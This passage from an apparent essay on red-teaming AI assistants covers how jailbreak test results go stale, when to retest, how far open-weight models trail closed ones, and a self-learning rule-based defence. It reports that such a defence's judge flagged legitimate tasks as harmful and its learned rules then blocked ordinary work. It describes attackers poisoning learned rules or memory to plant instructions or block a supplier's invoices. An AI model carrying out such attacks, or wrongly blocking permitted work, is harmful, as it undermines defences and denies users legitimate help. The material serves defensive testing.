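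Sharing an attack doesn't always help others much. Timm's team avoided copying public jailbreaks word for word because developers block the widely circulated ones. The ideas behind them lasted longer, and a person could find some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes of searching, according to FAR.AI's announcement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* makes the same point about combinations of simple public techniques. An attack tailored to one company's settings is also less useful to others than an attack on a model that millions of people use.

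Discovery cost therefore mainly measures the delay before the first break-in. What happens afterwards depends on how quickly the defender notices and repairs the weakness. Testers should report the cost of finding the attack, the cost of repeating it, and how long the owner took to stop it as separate figures. For an open-weight model, a high discovery cost does little more than delay the first break-in, because the owner can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

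### Why the evidence ages

The most obvious reason to repeat a test is that the system has changed. An update can fix one weakness and introduce another, even when the developer describes the new version as safer overall. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but in the other four domains it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

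Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much a model's protections can weaken with further training. They tested Tulu 3, an open model available in versions from successive stages of training. After the first stage of training on instructions, jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of harmful requests within ten attempts. The rate rose to 67% after the next stage and 90% after the last. A tester who relied on results from the first version would have greatly underestimated how often these attacks succeed against the finished model.

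Test evidence becomes outdated even when nobody changes the system. Attackers invent new methods, as the institute did with the constitutional classifiers, and use better models to carry out old methods. They may also get the same capability more cheaply. The assistant's job can change too, for instance when staff start using it for payments.

One aim of the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2024), is repeated testing throughout a system's life. A smaller organisation can't test continuously, but it can decide in advance which events will trigger a new test.

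| Event | What the company tests |
|---|---|
| The model, filter or settings change | Old attacks, ordinary mail and a new adaptive search, before staff switch |
| Somebody publishes an attack on the same model or filter | That attack and variations on it, within days |
| The assistant gets a new tool, language or group of users | Whatever the change exposes, after revising the threat model |
| The logs show signs of probing | Attacks like the ones in the logs, immediately |
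| A set date arrives | Everything, using the best attacking model then available |

Rerunning the old attacks after an update isn't enough, because the developer may have trained the new version to block exactly those. The company also needs to know that an update has happened, so if it uses a model on a developer's server, it should ask the developer to keep the version unchanged or to give notice of changes.

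A published security fix can help attackers find the weakness it repairs. *Open-weight models*, a web page by the research group Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost about $1,000. A change to a language model's filter may be harder to exploit this way than a fix to ordinary software like Firefox. Still, when a vendor publishes a fix, the company should install it and retest within days rather than wait for the next scheduled test.

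Probing is easiest to recognise across many messages. Each of the 660,000 queries in the attack on Anthropic's classifiers might have looked like an isolated failure, but together they formed a clear pattern. This is why the institute recommends monitoring traffic as a whole. Logs that show no probing don't justify skipping a test, because an attacker may be practising on a private copy of the system.

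### Choosing the date

If gaps open at random times and each test finds them all, a test every six months leaves a gap open for three months on average. Quarterly tests cut that to about six weeks and cost twice as much. Real tests miss some gaps, so the actual averages are longer. The company can test more often for tasks where a break-in would do the most damage.

The spread of attack tools gives another rough guide to when to test again. Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Users can often remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. If a new closed model can help someone break into the assistant in December, the company might expect comparable help to be freely available by June or July. It should test with the closed model soon after release and finish its repairs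 before June.

I would wait at most six months between tests, because the estimate could easily be too long. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It used different tests and an earlier model, GLM-5.2, so the two estimates don't show whether the gap has since widened.

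Even within the institute's study, the gap between GLM-5.2 and closed models depended on the task. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, against networks with no active defenders, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

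These gaps all give the age of closed models that an open one has already matched, so they don't show when an open model will match today's best closed models. The institute warned that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that closed ones made in April 2026. It also didn't test how well models write prompt injections, a skill that may spread faster or more slowly than hacking. Attackers who can pay for or jailbreak a closed model don't have to wait for an open one.

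Price matters as well as capability. On tasks that both models solved every time, the institute estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model, so a curve that stopped at the number they could afford last year may now be too short.

### Defences that learn from attacks

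Some researchers want the defence to update itself between tests. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new security rules after attacks succeed, without retraining the underlying model. When an AI agent finishes a task, a judge model reads the full record and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system turns the record into a rule about what to look for and how to respond. It groups related rules under more general ones. Before the next task, it adds the three most relevant rules, and any general rules above them, to the agent's instructions.

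The researchers tested the learning defence with two programs that keep revising their jailbreaks. Against an undefended DeepSeek V4 Flash, the programs succeeded on 98% and 50% of harmful requests. The learning defence cut those rates to 18% and 8%, while the best existing defence in the comparison cut them to 80% and 35%. The advantage was smaller on Kimi K3, which was harder to jailbreak to begin with. On that model, one of the programs succeeded 10% of the time against the learning defence and 12% against the best alternative.

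Much of the benefit came early. In a run on GLM-5.2, the attacker's overall success rate was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% when the researchers stopped the system from learning after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when they let it keep learning.

The system learns only from attacks that succeed and that the judge recognises. Somebody therefore has to suffer the first break-in, and an attack that gets past both the agent and the judge produces no rule. The researchers used the same model for both jobs, which makes shared mistakes more likely. They also acknowledge that the rules may not help against attacks very different from earlier ones. An opponent could hold back his best attack until he had a target worth using it on, much as armed forces reserve some radar modes for wartime.

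#### Steering the lessons

An opponent who knows that the defence learns can try to influence what it learns. In the email example, he might send attacks that look like invoices from a particular supplier. If the system responds by adding a rule against such invoices, the assistant will stop handling the real ones, and the opponent will have disrupted the company's work without stealing anything.

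Something similar happened in the experiments without an attacker. Some legitimate tasks involved steps that looked harmful, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked related legitimate work. The loss in performance was modest, but no attacker was trying to increase it. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent scored 66.9% with no rules, 64.7% with a fixed set learned from attacks, and 63.1% when the system kept learning.

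The attacker might also try to crowd out useful rules. Since the agent receives only a few rules at a time, he could provoke many that resemble the one he wants to displace. Grouping related rules and limiting how many come from each group should make this harder. More seriously, wording from his message might survive into a rule, which the agent would then treat as a trusted instruction in later tasks. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoned memories compromised agents across sessions. Their own attackers revised jailbreaks but did not try to corrupt the memory, so the results don't show how well the system would resist such an attack.

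#### Testing each set of rules

Every new rule changes the system that the testers approved. A rule that blocks one attack may interfere with another rule or stop ordinary work, so a success rate applies only to the set of rules that was tested. Retesting after every new rule would be impractical if the system writes several a day.

The company can instead add new rules to a separate copy of the assistant and release them together once a week. Before each release, it tests the copy on the old attacks and a set of ordinary messages, and a person reads the new rules and the emails that prompted them. The GLM-5.2 run suggests that the assistant would keep much of its protection between releases. The company could release an urgent rule sooner, after a shorter check.

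A weekly check of this kind is still mostly static. Every few months, the company should also have a red team try to corrupt the memory. The team succeeds if it blocks a named supplier's invoices or plants an instruction that survives until the next day. The company should keep earlier sets of rules so it can restore one if the newest turns out to be poisoned, and it should identify the set the testers used in each published result.
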